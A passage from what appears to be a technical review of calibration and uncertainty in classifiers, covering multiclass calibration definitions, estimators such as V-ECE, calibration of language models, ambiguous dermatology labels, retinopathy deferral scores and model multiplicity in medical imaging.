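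*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the differences between human and model errors are useful. It compares 13 models with three sets of human labels on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The models were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate and the human labels 81.9% to 82.8%, but people did better than the models on the pictures where the models had low confidence. A simple method of combining human and model answers beat people alone, models alone and pairs of models.

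Pairs of models did worse because the models tended to make the same mistakes, even when Liu and colleagues trained them on different people's labels or used different network designs. A second model may therefore be a weaker check than a less accurate person. The people in this experiment were labelling tiny pictures of everyday things, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to experts. The reason for it should, since a reviewer can catch a model's error only by getting that case right.

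## Calibration of the probabilities given to the other classes

Many systems select cases for human review by the probability of a class other than the predicted one. For example, a system that classifies a skin lesion as harmless may still refer the patient to a doctor if it gives melanoma a probability of at least 0.10. Confidence calibration covers only the probability of the predicted class, so it does not assess the probabilities this rule uses.

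*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three classes. The classifier outputs only two lists of probabilities, each half of the time. Each cell below gives the predicted probability of a class, followed by the class's true share among the cases that received that list.

| List | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
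| First | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0, 0.2 |

The top probability is always 0.6, and the answers are right 60% of the time overall (70% for one list and 50% for the other), so the confidence calibration is perfect. But in the bottom row, the third class has a predicted probability of 0 even though it is the true class in a fifth of cases. The example shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they are in real networks.

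### Four definitions

Let s be the list of probabilities for an input, with s_j the probability of class j. Let c be the predicted class and Y the true class. The four definitions differ in which inputs they group before comparing probabilities with frequencies.

- Confidence calibration groups inputs by their top probability: P(Y = c | s_c = p) = p.
- Top-label calibration groups them by top probability and predicted class: P(Y = c | c = i, s_c = p) = p for every class i.
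- Class-wise calibration takes one class at a time and groups inputs by its probability: P(Y = j | s_j = p) = p for every class j.
- Full-vector calibration groups only inputs with the same complete list: P(Y = j | s) = s_j for every class j.

In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) argue for top-label calibration because people receive a diagnosis together with its probability. A patient told that they have disease D with probability 0.6 wants to know what share of people with that same result have D. Confidence calibration only gives the share of correct predictions among everyone whose top probability was 0.6, whatever the disease.

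Confidence calibration and top-label calibration can differ greatly. Gupta and Ramdas found that a ResNet-50 network's predictions on CIFAR-10 with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 looked almost perfectly calibrated as a group, but they were right only about 20% of the time for one predicted class and about 90% of the time for another. Across four networks, the top-label version of the expected calibration error was often two to three times the confidence version. Some papers, including *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), use "top-label calibration" to mean confidence calibration, so readers need to check the formula.

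Class-wise calibration covers every class but doesn't guarantee confidence calibration. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of 40 predictions that pass every class-wise check. Twenty of them have a top probability of 0.40, but only seven of those (35%) are right. The class-wise checks don't detect this because they group all predictions that give a class a probability of 0.40, including those that give another class 0.60.

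Full-vector calibration implies the other three. Lane points out that full-vector calibration matters most when an action depends on less likely outcomes with severe consequences, as in the referral rule.

### An example with skin lesions

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 lesions a probability of 0.80 for naevus (an ordinary mole), 0.15 for seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth) and 0.05 for melanoma. Of these lesions, 80 are naevi, 5 are keratoses and 15 are melanomas. The classifier calls all of them naevi and is right 80% of the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But melanoma is three times as common as predicted, and a rule that refers lesions with a melanoma probability of at least 0.10 would miss all 15 melanomas.

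Silva Filho and colleagues show that such a threshold equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, so 0.10 is right if a missed melanoma costs nine times as much as a needless referral. If 5 of the 100 lesions were melanomas, referring nobody would cost 5 × 9 = 45, and referring everyone would cost 95. With 15 melanomas, referring nobody costs 135 and referring everyone costs 85, so the wrong probability leads the rule to the wrong choice.

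A class-wise check of the melanoma probability might show no error. Suppose the classifier also gives a melanoma probability of 0.05 to 200 other lesions, which it classifies as keratoses and none of which are melanomas. Then 15 of the 300 lesions with that probability are melanomas, exactly 5%. Each cell in the table gives the average probability followed by the true share.

| Predicted class | Lesions | Naevus | Keratosis | Melanoma |
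|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 100 | 80%, 80% | 15%, 5% | 5%, 15% |
| Keratosis | 200 | 15%, 20% | 80%, 80% | 5%, 0% |
| All | 300 | 37%, 40% | 58%, 55% | 5%, 5% |

In both groups, the top probability is 0.80 and 80% of the answers are right, so the classifier also passes the top-label check. Separating the lesions by predicted class reveals the error in the melanoma column. Class-wise checks of the other two classes would also find errors. For instance, only 5 of the 100 lesions with a keratosis probability of 0.15 are keratoses.

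### Confusion calibration

The comparison in the table is a check of confusion calibration, which is a descriptive label and not a standard term. Among inputs predicted as class i, the average probability of each other class j should equal the share whose true class is j. This follows from full-vector calibration in two steps. First, full-vector calibration means that P(Y = j | s) = s_j for every list s. Second, the list determines the predicted class, so we can average both sides over all the lists that lead to the prediction i:

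P(Y = j | c = i) = average of s_j over inputs with c = i

The left side is the confusion-matrix count for true class j and predicted class i, divided by the total for predicted class i. To check the equation, an evaluator adds up the probability lists of all inputs predicted as class i and compares the totals with the matrix column for that predicted class. The sums use every input in the column, so the check needs much less data than checking each list separately.

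A classifier must pass this check to have full-vector calibration, but passing doesn't guarantee it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues built a second classifier that gives each of six lists of probabilities equally often and passes the confidence and class-wise checks. It also passes the top-label and confusion checks. The table shows the two lists for which it predicts class 2.

| Probabilities from the model | True shares of the classes |
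|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |

Class 1's average probability and true share are both 0.2, so the confusion check finds no error. But class 1 never occurs with the top list and occurs 40% of the time with the bottom list.

### Why the full list is hard to check

Checking full-vector calibration directly requires many inputs with nearly the same list of predicted probabilities. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible lists for three classes, 286 for four, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures in ten classes, or about one picture for every nine lists. Even 100 pictures per list would give only rough estimates, since the estimate of a true class share of 5% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Gupta and Ramdas put the practical limit at four or five classes.

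With so little data per list, even a perfectly calibrated model appears to have a large calibration error. Vaicenavicius and colleagues estimated the size of this apparent error by consistency resampling. They drew a random sample of a network's predictions, then used the network's own probabilities to draw an artificial true class for each prediction. The network is perfectly calibrated on this artificial data, so any error they measured on it comes from chance and the choice of bins.

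The table shows their results for three networks on CIFAR-10 with equally sized bins. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the average probabilities and the true shares in each bin, averaged over the predictions. Each cell gives the measured error followed by the error expected from a perfectly calibrated model.

| Network | Accuracy | Top probability only | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
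| LeNet | 72.7% | 0.007, 0.010 | 0.219, 0.215 |
| DenseNet | 93.3% | 0.038, 0.002 | 0.059, 0.029 |
| ResNet | 93.4% | 0.043, 0.002 | 0.059, 0.022 |

Almost all of LeNet's full-list error of 0.219 would appear even with perfect calibration, although the error for its top probability is only 0.007. The top probability already shows that DenseNet and ResNet are miscalibrated. With bins adapted to the data, DenseNet's full-list error was 0.041, compared with 0.007 expected under perfect calibration. This excess is about the same as for its top probability, so it isn't clear that these networks have further errors lower in the list.

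Wider bins reduce the noise but can hide real errors, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that with fixed bins and unlimited data, the measured error is never higher than the true one and is often lower. They recommend testing whether a measured error is larger than chance would produce, instead of ranking models by their raw errors.

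### Checks on pairs of classes and groups of inputs

Lane describes a pairwise approach, which splits the problem into comparisons between every two classes, six for four classes and 499,500 for a thousand. One version keeps only inputs whose true class is one of the two and rescales the probabilities of those two classes to add up to 1. Of the first 100 lesions, 80 are naevi and 15 are melanomas. The rescaled melanoma probability is 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%, but the true share of melanomas among these 95 lesions is 15 / 95, or 15.8%.

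The six-list classifier also fails this check. For the list 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, the rescaled probability of class 1 against class 2 is 14%, but class 1 never occurs. Errors can still cancel when different lists have the same ratio between two classes, and a comparison of two rare classes may have very little data.

One can also group the inputs by what they show. In *Beyond Probability Partitions*, Yang, Zhan and Gan define the partitioned calibration error. They compare the average predicted probabilities in each group with the true class shares, then average the differences, weighted by group size. They can repeat this for several ways of dividing the inputs. Confusion calibration is a case of this framework in which the inputs are grouped by predicted class.

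Yang and colleagues showed why such groups are needed with a network that sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into two broad classes, each covering five kinds of object. They corrected its probabilities using the test labels, which made the calibration nearly perfect overall. But the network was still underconfident on aeroplanes, cars, birds, dogs, frogs and horses taken together, and overconfident on cats, deer, ships and trucks.

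They then trained a program to find useful groups from the network's features and fitted a separate temperature for each group. On the same two-class task, this reduced the partitioned calibration error from 0.0174 with a single temperature to 0.0141, and the ordinary calibration error from 0.0157 to 0.0118. On the original tasks with up to 1,000 classes, their main comparisons use only the error of the top probability. They add that their method also did best on proper scoring rules, which take the other probabilities into account but don't measure their calibration separately.

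### Kernel tests and V-ECE

Kernel tests compare inputs with similar predicted probabilities instead of sorting inputs into fixed groups. For each input, an evaluator writes the true class as a list with a 1 for that class and 0 for the others, then subtracts the model's probabilities. If the model is calibrated, these differences average to zero among inputs with the same predicted probabilities. The evaluator takes pairs of inputs, multiplies their differences class by class and adds up the products. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two lists of probabilities are, gives more weight to pairs with similar probabilities. The weighted average is positive if inputs with similar probabilities tend to have differences in the same direction.

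In the lesion example, suppose the kernel is 1 for identical lists and 0 for different ones. The average differences are 0, −0.10 and +0.10 for the first 100 lesions, and +0.05, 0 and −0.05 for the other 200. The test then gives about 0.004, while a calibrated model would give 0 apart from chance variation. This number can help decide whether a model is calibrated, but it is hard to interpret as an error in the probabilities. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes kernel calibration error as a separate measure, not an estimate of the usual calibration error.

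Their own method, V-ECE, estimates the error on the scale of the probabilities. The most common version is the L1 error, which adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities and the true shares for each list and averages the sums over all inputs. V-ECE relies on a recalibrator, a program that learns to correct a model's probabilities from labelled examples, using only the probabilities themselves. The procedure has four steps:

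1. Split the labelled test predictions into five parts and train the recalibrator on four of them.
2. For each prediction in the remaining part, record whether the recalibrator would raise or lower the probability of each class.
3. If it would raise a probability, subtract that probability from the truth, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for any other. If it would lower the probability, subtract the truth from the probability. Add the results over all classes.
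4. Repeat this with each of the other parts held out, and average the results.

For the first 100 lesions, a good recalibrator would raise the melanoma probability and lower the keratosis probability. Each change contributes 0.10 on average, for a total of 0.20. For the other 200, it would raise the naevus probability and lower the melanoma probability, and these changes contribute 0.05 each, for a total of 0.10. The average over all 300 lesions is 0.133, which is the correct L1 error.

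Only the direction of each correction affects the estimate. If the recalibrator lowered the melanoma probability for the first 100 lesions, those lesions would contribute −0.10 instead of +0.10. Wrong directions can therefore only reduce the expected estimate, so V-ECE does not overestimate the error on average.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, trained on tabular data. True calibration errors are normally unknown, so they used another model to learn how each classifier's probabilities related to the real outcomes, treated this relation as the truth, and drew new labels from it. V-ECE was the most accurate of the five methods that could handle more than two classes. It recovered a median of 72% of the true L1 error and overestimated the error in 5% to 10% of trials across three error measures. An older kernel estimator overestimated it in 99% of trials.

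At that rate, a classifier with a true L1 error of 0.057, the median in the benchmark, would get an estimate of about 0.041. A low estimate therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is well calibrated, because the recalibrator may have missed some of the error. The test also depends on how realistic the artificial labels were, and Berta and colleagues acknowledge that images or other kinds of models may show different patterns.

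A single average can also be small even when the error on a rare, dangerous class is large in relative terms. The framework allows weighted errors, so an evaluator could give melanoma more weight or measure its error alone.

### Adding probabilities within a group

Some decisions depend only on the total probability of a group of classes. In the street-camera example from the first section, car was the most probable class at 0.40, but pedestrian and cyclist together had 0.55, so the object was more likely to be a person than a car. If a model has full-vector calibration, the totals for any grouping of its classes are calibrated too.

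The choice of groups determines which errors can be seen. For the first 100 lesions, the total for "not a naevus" is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and 20% of them are not naevi, so there appears to be no error. The total for "harmless" is 0.95, but only 85% are harmless. Groups therefore need to match the decision that depends on them. Vaicenavicius and colleagues plotted the calibration of LeNet's totals for three groups of CIFAR-10 classes and found only small errors, but they grouped the classes by class number, which put birds with cars and aeroplanes. Their result gives little information about whether the network's total for "animal" is reliable.

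Hierarchical selective classification uses such totals to give a coarser answer when no single class is probable enough. It starts from the most probable class and moves up the taxonomy until the total probability reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a model gives a picture probabilities of 0.45 for Samoyed, 0.40 for husky, 0.05 for Siamese cat and 0.10 for taxi, and the threshold is 0.80. "Samoyed" is below the threshold, but "dog" has a total of 0.85, so the answer is "dog". Ordinary selective classification would give no answer. A higher threshold makes the answers more likely to be correct but less specific.

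The method can be dangerous if the total probabilities are wrong. With a threshold of 0.90 and a taxonomy that groups naevus and keratosis as "harmless", the first 100 lesions would all be labelled "harmless" with a total probability of 0.95. A user would expect 5 of those labels to be wrong, but 15 are. "Harmless" is right more often than "naevus", but it is also more reassuring about the most important diagnosis.

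### Language models and answers with the same meaning

Language models raise the same issue because they can word one answer in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" or "It's Paris", and its confidence in the answer is the total probability of all such wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimated this total by asking each question 50 times and grouping the responses by meaning. The largest group was the model's answer, and that group's share of the responses was the confidence. Simple text rules grouped some of the mathematics answers, and another language model grouped the rest.

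Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia, factual questions and mathematics. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, training on examples of good answers largely preserved calibration, but later training on preferences between answers made it much worse.

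One explanation is that good calibration is a by-product of ordinary training. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence was 70%, it could predict text better by lowering the probability of every wording of its main answer. Training should lead to such a simple correction if the model can estimate from the question alone which answer it will give. Training on preferences has a different goal, so it doesn't guarantee good calibration.

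The explanation also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons step by step, since its final answer then depends on reasoning it has not yet written. Base models were indeed poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned first, but they were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the responses was much lower than its accuracy.

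These tests covered only the largest group of answers. A user who asks about a set of symptoms might care more about a rare but serious illness that appears in 2 of the 50 responses. Checking whether that illness's share is reliable requires testing full-vector calibration, and 50 responses are too few to estimate such a small share precisely.

Using the same responses to choose the answer and measure the model's confidence in it also overstates that confidence on average. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. In ten responses, the more common answer will have an average share of 62%, although its true probability is 50%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing the answer from one set of responses and measuring its share in another, which would give an average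 share of 50% in this example.

Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of difficult questions. For most combinations of model and question set, their method gave a lower calibration error than asking the model to state its confidence. But their theory shows that a lower measured error can be less accurate. For some moderately close questions, using separate responses gives a lower calibration error than reusing the same ones, but that error is further from the value that unlimited responses would give. The method's confidence also measures only how consistent the answers are, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a confidence of 100%.

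### When a calibrated model is useless

The stricter definitions also allow useless models like the one in the first section, which had an expected calibration error of 0. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that a model has full-vector calibration if it reports the overall shares of the classes for every input.

This model would give each of the 300 lesions a probability of 0.40 for naevus, 0.55 for keratosis and 0.05 for melanoma. It would pass all the checks above that depend only on the probabilities, including those for full-vector and confusion calibration. But the melanoma probability would never reach 0.10, so the referral rule would still miss all 15 melanomas.

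The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, shows the difference. For each input, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), so lower is better. Silva Filho and colleagues explain how to split its average into calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss measures how far each list of probabilities is from the true shares of the classes among the inputs given that list. Refinement loss is the loss that remains after the probabilities are corrected to match those shares, and it is high when a model gives the same list to inputs from different classes. The table compares the original classifier with a corrected version, whose probabilities match the true shares for each of its two lists, and with the model that reports only the overall shares.

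| Model | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score | Melanomas referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0.010 | 0.325 | 0.335 | 0 of 15 |
| Corrected | 80% | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 15 of 15 |
| Overall shares only | 55% | 0 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0 of 15 |

The original model's calibration loss is only 3% of its Brier score, but correcting it raises the number of melanomas referred from none to all 15. A calibration error that is small on average can therefore matter a lot if it affects the probability used to make a decision. Finding the 15 melanomas still requires referring 100 patients, because the corrected model gives all 100 lesions the same probabilities. Referring fewer patients without missing any melanomas would require a classifier that can distinguish some of the harmless lesions from the melanomas.

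## Skin and eye diagnosis, where some confusions are dangerous

Melanoma and an ordinary naevus both grow from the skin's pigment cells, and an early melanoma can look much like a naevus. A taxonomy based on tissue or appearance would put them side by side, so calling a melanoma a naevus would count as a mild mistake. For the patient it may be the worst possible mistake, since an untreated melanoma can spread and kill. Calling a naevus a seborrhoeic keratosis would count as a more serious mistake under the same taxonomy, although both conditions are harmless.

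The same problem arises with diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade it by severity, and a patient at one grade may need only a routine check-up while a patient at the next grade needs treatment.

### When dermatologists disagree

The lesion example in the previous section assumed the true class of each lesion was known. In practice, the label is often a majority vote. If seven of ten dermatologists call a lesion a naevus and three call it a melanoma, the label is "naevus" and does not record the three melanoma votes.

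*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why majority-vote labels make a model overconfident. Temperature scaling picks the temperature that gives the labels the highest probability on average. Suppose a group of lesions is labelled "naevus" because each got 7 of 10 votes for it, and the model already ranks naevus first. Raising the naevus probability towards 1 always improves the fit to these labels, so this group pulls the temperature down. If the target were the votes themselves, the best naevus probability would be 0.70, and a model that gave more than that would need a higher temperature. The final temperature also depends on the other lesions, but the majority labels make it too low.

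Tao and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data with three clusters of points. Readers agreed on the two outer clusters and split 70–30 on the middle one. Temperature scaling on the majority labels lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. But it raised the ECE against individual readers' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%, averaged over 100 random draws of one reader's label per point. A standard check would therefore have shown an improvement while the model became more overconfident about the disputed cases.

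Their remedies leave the model unchanged and correct only its probabilities:

- Soft-label temperature scaling fits one temperature to the shares of the votes.
- Monte Carlo temperature scaling fits it to the label of one randomly chosen reader per image. Over many images, the random choices average out to the same target.
- Dirichlet-Soft recomputes the score of each class from the scores of all the classes, so it can move probability from one particular class to another.
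- Soft isotonic regression adjusts only the top probability, using a step function fitted to the votes.
- Label-smooth temperature scaling needs no individual votes. If the model gives the majority label 80% on average, the method spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all the classes and fits the temperature to that target.

The table shows results for two networks on ISIC 2019, a set of about 25,000 images of eight skin conditions. Each cell gives the ECE of the top probability, then the class-wise error averaged over the eight conditions. Both are percentages measured against individual readers' labels.

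| Correction | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9, 6.6 | 21.3, 6.2 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 18.7, 5.0 | 17.0, 5.5 |
| Dirichlet, majority labels | 20.0, 5.3 | 18.5, 5.0 |
| Temperature, all votes | 9.8, 3.0 | 7.1, 3.4 |
| Temperature, one reader per image | 10.1, 3.1 | 7.5, 3.4 |
| Temperature, label smoothing | 9.3, 3.0 | 15.5, 4.5 |
| Isotonic, all votes | 1.8, 4.4 | 2.1, 5.7 |
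| Dirichlet-Soft, all votes | 8.4, 2.1 | 6.3, 1.6 |

When both were fitted to majority labels, the Dirichlet correction calibrated the top probability worse than a single temperature did, although it is far more flexible. When fitted to the readers' votes, it more than halved the error. Using one random reader's label per image worked nearly as well as using all the votes, which could save a hospital a lot of annotation. Label smoothing worked for one network but barely helped the other, whose confidence poorly predicted how much readers disagree.

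Isotonic regression looks best by far when only the top probability counts. But its class-wise error is much higher than Dirichlet-Soft's and, for ViT-S/16, slightly higher than that of temperature scaling on majority labels. A rule that refers patients based on their melanoma probability, even when the top answer is "naevus", would do better with Dirichlet-Soft.

Tao and colleagues simulated the readers in this experiment because ISIC 2019 has no public record of how several doctors read each image. They generated nine labels per image from a confusion matrix, which they set to match the 75% average agreement in a published study of dermatologists. The matrix assumes, rather than measures, that a reader calls a melanoma a naevus 14% of the time and a naevus a melanoma 15% of the time. It also applies the same 14% to obvious and subtle melanomas, whereas real readers would disagree mostly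 about the subtle ones.

The same matrix produced the labels for fitting and for testing, so the skin results mainly show that the methods can recover a pattern of disagreement built into the data. Tao and colleagues warn against relying on the exact size of the errors. Calibration also improved on data labeled by real people. On CIFAR-10 pictures with about 51 human labels each, fitting the temperature to the votes instead of the majority label lowered one network's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. On sentence pairs with 100 labels each, the same change lowered ECE from 10.6% to 3.2%.

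A model perfectly calibrated to the votes would still not give the probability of cancer. If 15% of readers call a lesion a melanoma, the chance that a biopsy finds melanoma could be much lower or higher. In the simulation, a model that matched the readers would give every ordinary naevus a melanoma probability of about 0.15, so they would all be referred under the earlier threshold of 0.10. Past biopsy results, where they exist, are a better target than votes for deciding who needs a biopsy, though votes are the right target for predicting what the next doctor will say.

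### Whether calibration still makes sense

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, a 2022 paper on language tasks by Baan, Aziz, Plank and Fernández, questions measuring calibration when people genuinely disagree about the answer. As Tao and colleagues summarise it, no single answer is correct in such cases, so the ECE has no proper reference. The paper proposes measuring uncertainty for each input instead.

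Suppose that for each of 100 pairs of sentences, 60% of people think that one sentence follows from the other and 40% do not, and a model gives exactly those probabilities. The model then matches the majority every time with a confidence of 0.60. Its ordinary ECE is 0.40, even though its probabilities match the split in human answers perfectly.

Tao and colleagues keep the ECE but draw the reference label from the votes, which reduces the error in this example to about 0. They argue that this reflects what a user sees when a single person provides the label. This change doesn't fully answer the objection, because overconfidence on some inputs can still cancel out underconfidence on others. They also report the Brier score against the votes, which avoids the cancellation by comparing the predicted distribution with the vote distribution for each input.

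### Which classes the doubt concerns

Readers' votes show where people are unsure. To see where a model is unsure, we can run it many times with small random changes to its weights and see how its predicted probabilities vary. The usual summary is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average probabilities minus the average entropy of each run's probabilities. It is 0 when every run gives the same probabilities. Because it is a single number, it can be the same for doubt between two harmless grades as for doubt between a harmless grade and a dangerous one.

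In February 2026, Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divided this number among the classes. The share of class k is

C_k = (variance of its probability across runs) / (2 × its average probability)

The shares add up to approximately the mutual information. Dividing the variance by the average probability matters for rare diseases, because variance alone would hide doubt about them. If a class has an average probability of 0.01, its variance cannot exceed about 0.01, however much the runs disagree.

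They tested the method on photographs of the retina from three public collections, 39,970 in all. They merged the two most severe of the usual five grades, leaving grades 0 to 3. They treated grades 0 (no disease) and 1 (mild) as safe and grades 2 (moderate) and 3 (severe) as critical, meaning that the patient needs treatment. Their cross-boundary score, called CBEC, measures doubt between the two groups:

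CBEC = Σ √(C_i × C_j) × max(0, −r_ij)

The sum covers every pair of a safe grade i and a critical grade j, and r_ij is the correlation between their probabilities across runs. A pair adds to the score only if the predictions for both grades are uncertain and one probability tends to fall when the other rises.

Suppose half of the runs give an image a probability of 0.9 for grade 0 and 0.1 for grade 2, and the other half give 0.7 and 0.3. Both variances are about 0.01 and the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so C₀ is 0.00625 and C₂ is 0.025. The correlation is −1, so the score is √(0.00625 × 0.025) = 0.0125. If the runs had given the same probabilities to grades 0 and 1 instead, the mutual information would be identical but the cross-boundary score would be 0.

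Averaged over the 7,948 test pictures, the doubt was concentrated between grades 0 and 2. The table gives the average contribution of each pair, multiplied by 1,000.

| | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 0 | 5.08 | 2.37 |
| Grade 1 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

The pair of grades 0 and 2 accounts for 62% of the total. For comparison, the value for grades 2 and 3, both critical, is 0.39. Toure and Stephens report that the average across the boundary between safe and critical grades is 10.6 times the average within the critical group and 2.7 times the average within the safe group. These ratios seem to include the zeros on the diagonal, where a grade is paired with itself. Without those zeros, the ratios would be about 5 and 1.4, so doubt between the two safe grades was not much weaker than the average doubt across the boundary.

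The model's errors follow the same pattern. It labelled 548 of the 1,322 grade 2 pictures as grade 0, along with 107 of the 455 grade 3 pictures. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 70% for always answering "grade 0". It recognised only 28% of the grade 3 pictures as grade 3 and missed essentially all of the grade 1 pictures.

### Sending doubtful cases to a doctor

A hospital could use such a score to decide which pictures a doctor should check. Toure and Stephens ranked the pictures by several scores and removed the most doubtful first. They then measured the share of the remaining critical pictures that the model labelled safe, here called the critical miss rate. They reported this rate with 80% of all pictures remaining, and also averaged it over every possible share remaining, from none to all.

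They compared three ways of producing the varied runs. The main one was a Bayesian network, which learns a probability distribution for its weights. Another, MC dropout, randomly switches off parts of an ordinary network. Each table cell gives the average critical miss rate, then the rate when the model handles 80% of the pictures.

| Score for deferring | Bayesian network | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
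| Entropy of the average list | 0.604, 0.401 | 0.249, 0.294 |
| Mutual information | 0.436, 0.339 | 0.425, 0.459 |
| Largest C_k among critical grades | 0.285, 0.302 | 0.419, 0.390 |
| Cross-boundary score | 0.416, 0.335 | 0.197, 0.316 |

With the Bayesian network, the cross-boundary score was only slightly better than mutual information, and the difference was not statistically significant. The largest share among the critical grades did much better. With MC dropout, the cross-boundary score had by far the lowest average, although plain entropy was slightly better at the 80% setting. With the remaining method, an ensemble of five separately trained networks, the cross-boundary score also had the lowest average, 0.223. So the score can help, but a hospital would need to test it on labelled cases from its own system before relying on it.

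A simpler option also worth testing is to merge the grades into "safe" and "critical" and compute the mutual information of that two-class answer. When Toure and Stephens did this with the Bayesian network, the average miss rate was 0.284, which tied the best result in the table. They left this method out of the main comparison because it lies outside their framework and sometimes fails numerically when the model is nearly certain.

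The miss rate can mislead because it leaves out the critical pictures that go to a doctor. For the Bayesian network at the 80% setting, the number of missed pictures can be calculated from the published figures. With no deferral, the model labels 655 of the 1,777 critical pictures safe, a miss rate of 37%. Deferring by entropy raises the rate to 40% but lowers the number of missed pictures to about 413, because many critical pictures now go to a doctor. Deferring by mutual information leaves about 401 missed, and deferring by the largest critical share leaves about 390. Each method sends the same number of pictures to a doctor, roughly 1,590. The last two methods have miss rates of 34% and 30%, but this difference amounts to only about 11 more critical pictures caught, if the doctors read theirs correctly.

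### Equally accurate models, different diagnoses

Those runs varied a single trained system, but training the same system again can also change a patient's diagnosis. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) used five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each kind, they trained each of four network designs 50 times, making 1,000 models in total. The models in each set of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

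Their measure of agreement is called adjusted pairwise prediction agreement (APPA). For one image, if n_c of the M models choose class c, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree is

PPA = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (M(M − 1))

APPA rescales this so that 1 means all models agree and 0 means their predictions are spread as evenly as possible over the classes. Suppose 40 of 50 models call a breast scan benign and 10 call it malignant. Two randomly chosen models agree with probability 0.67. The lowest possible probability, for a 25–25 split, is 0.49, so APPA is (0.67 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.36.

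The share of images on which any models disagreed ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with one design to 50% for breast scans with another. The 50% includes scans on which only one of the 50 models gave a different prediction. Two randomly chosen models of that design disagreed on about 11% of the breast scans, which is closer to the risk that a patient's result depends on which copy the hospital installs.

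APPA treats all classes alike, as error consistency does. If 25 of 50 models assign a retina to grade 2 and the other 25 to grade 3, APPA for the four grades is 0.33, the same as for an even split between grades 0 and 2. Merging the grades into safe and critical before computing APPA would give 1 for the first split and 0 for the second, which fits the treatment decision better.

"Equally accurate" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Lockfisch and colleagues compared confidence intervals for the error rates and could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best of their group. But such intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. McNemar's test is more sensitive because it uses the individual images on which two models differ. With this test, only 12% of the other models of one design on abdominal CT were statistically indistinguishable from the best one on the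 test set. That figure may exaggerate the differences, since the model that scores best out of 50 on a test set probably does so partly by luck. Still, every group had some other models that were indistinguishable from its best.

An ensemble of several models can use the disagreement by answering only when all its models agree. For ensembles of ten ResNet50 models, agreement between two ensembles was 96.2% on the retinal scans that both answered, compared with 94.6% for two single models. On breast scans, agreement was lower for ensembles (87.9%) than for single models (90.0%). All the models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer, which happened repeatedly on the chest X-rays.

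### Few cases of the dangerous disease

The breast test set has only 156 scans. The best model of one design had an error rate of 7.1%, but the interval test could not distinguish it from models with error rates up to about 17.9%. Recall for a single rare class is even less certain, because it is estimated only from the test cases of that class.

The eye model recognised 128 of 455 grade 3 pictures, so its recall of 28% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 32%. Few hospitals have that many severe cases to test on. If a model finds all of 20 melanomas, its true miss rate could be as high as 17%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the model would have to find every melanoma in a set of about 370. If one lesion in a thousand is a melanoma, a random sample would need about 370,000 lesions to include that many.

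Testers can deliberately collect dangerous cases instead. This gives a better estimate of recall if those cases resemble the ones the model will be used on. But it makes the disease far more common in the test set than in practice, which distorts precision and any other measure that depends on the class mix.

### Clinics with different disease rates

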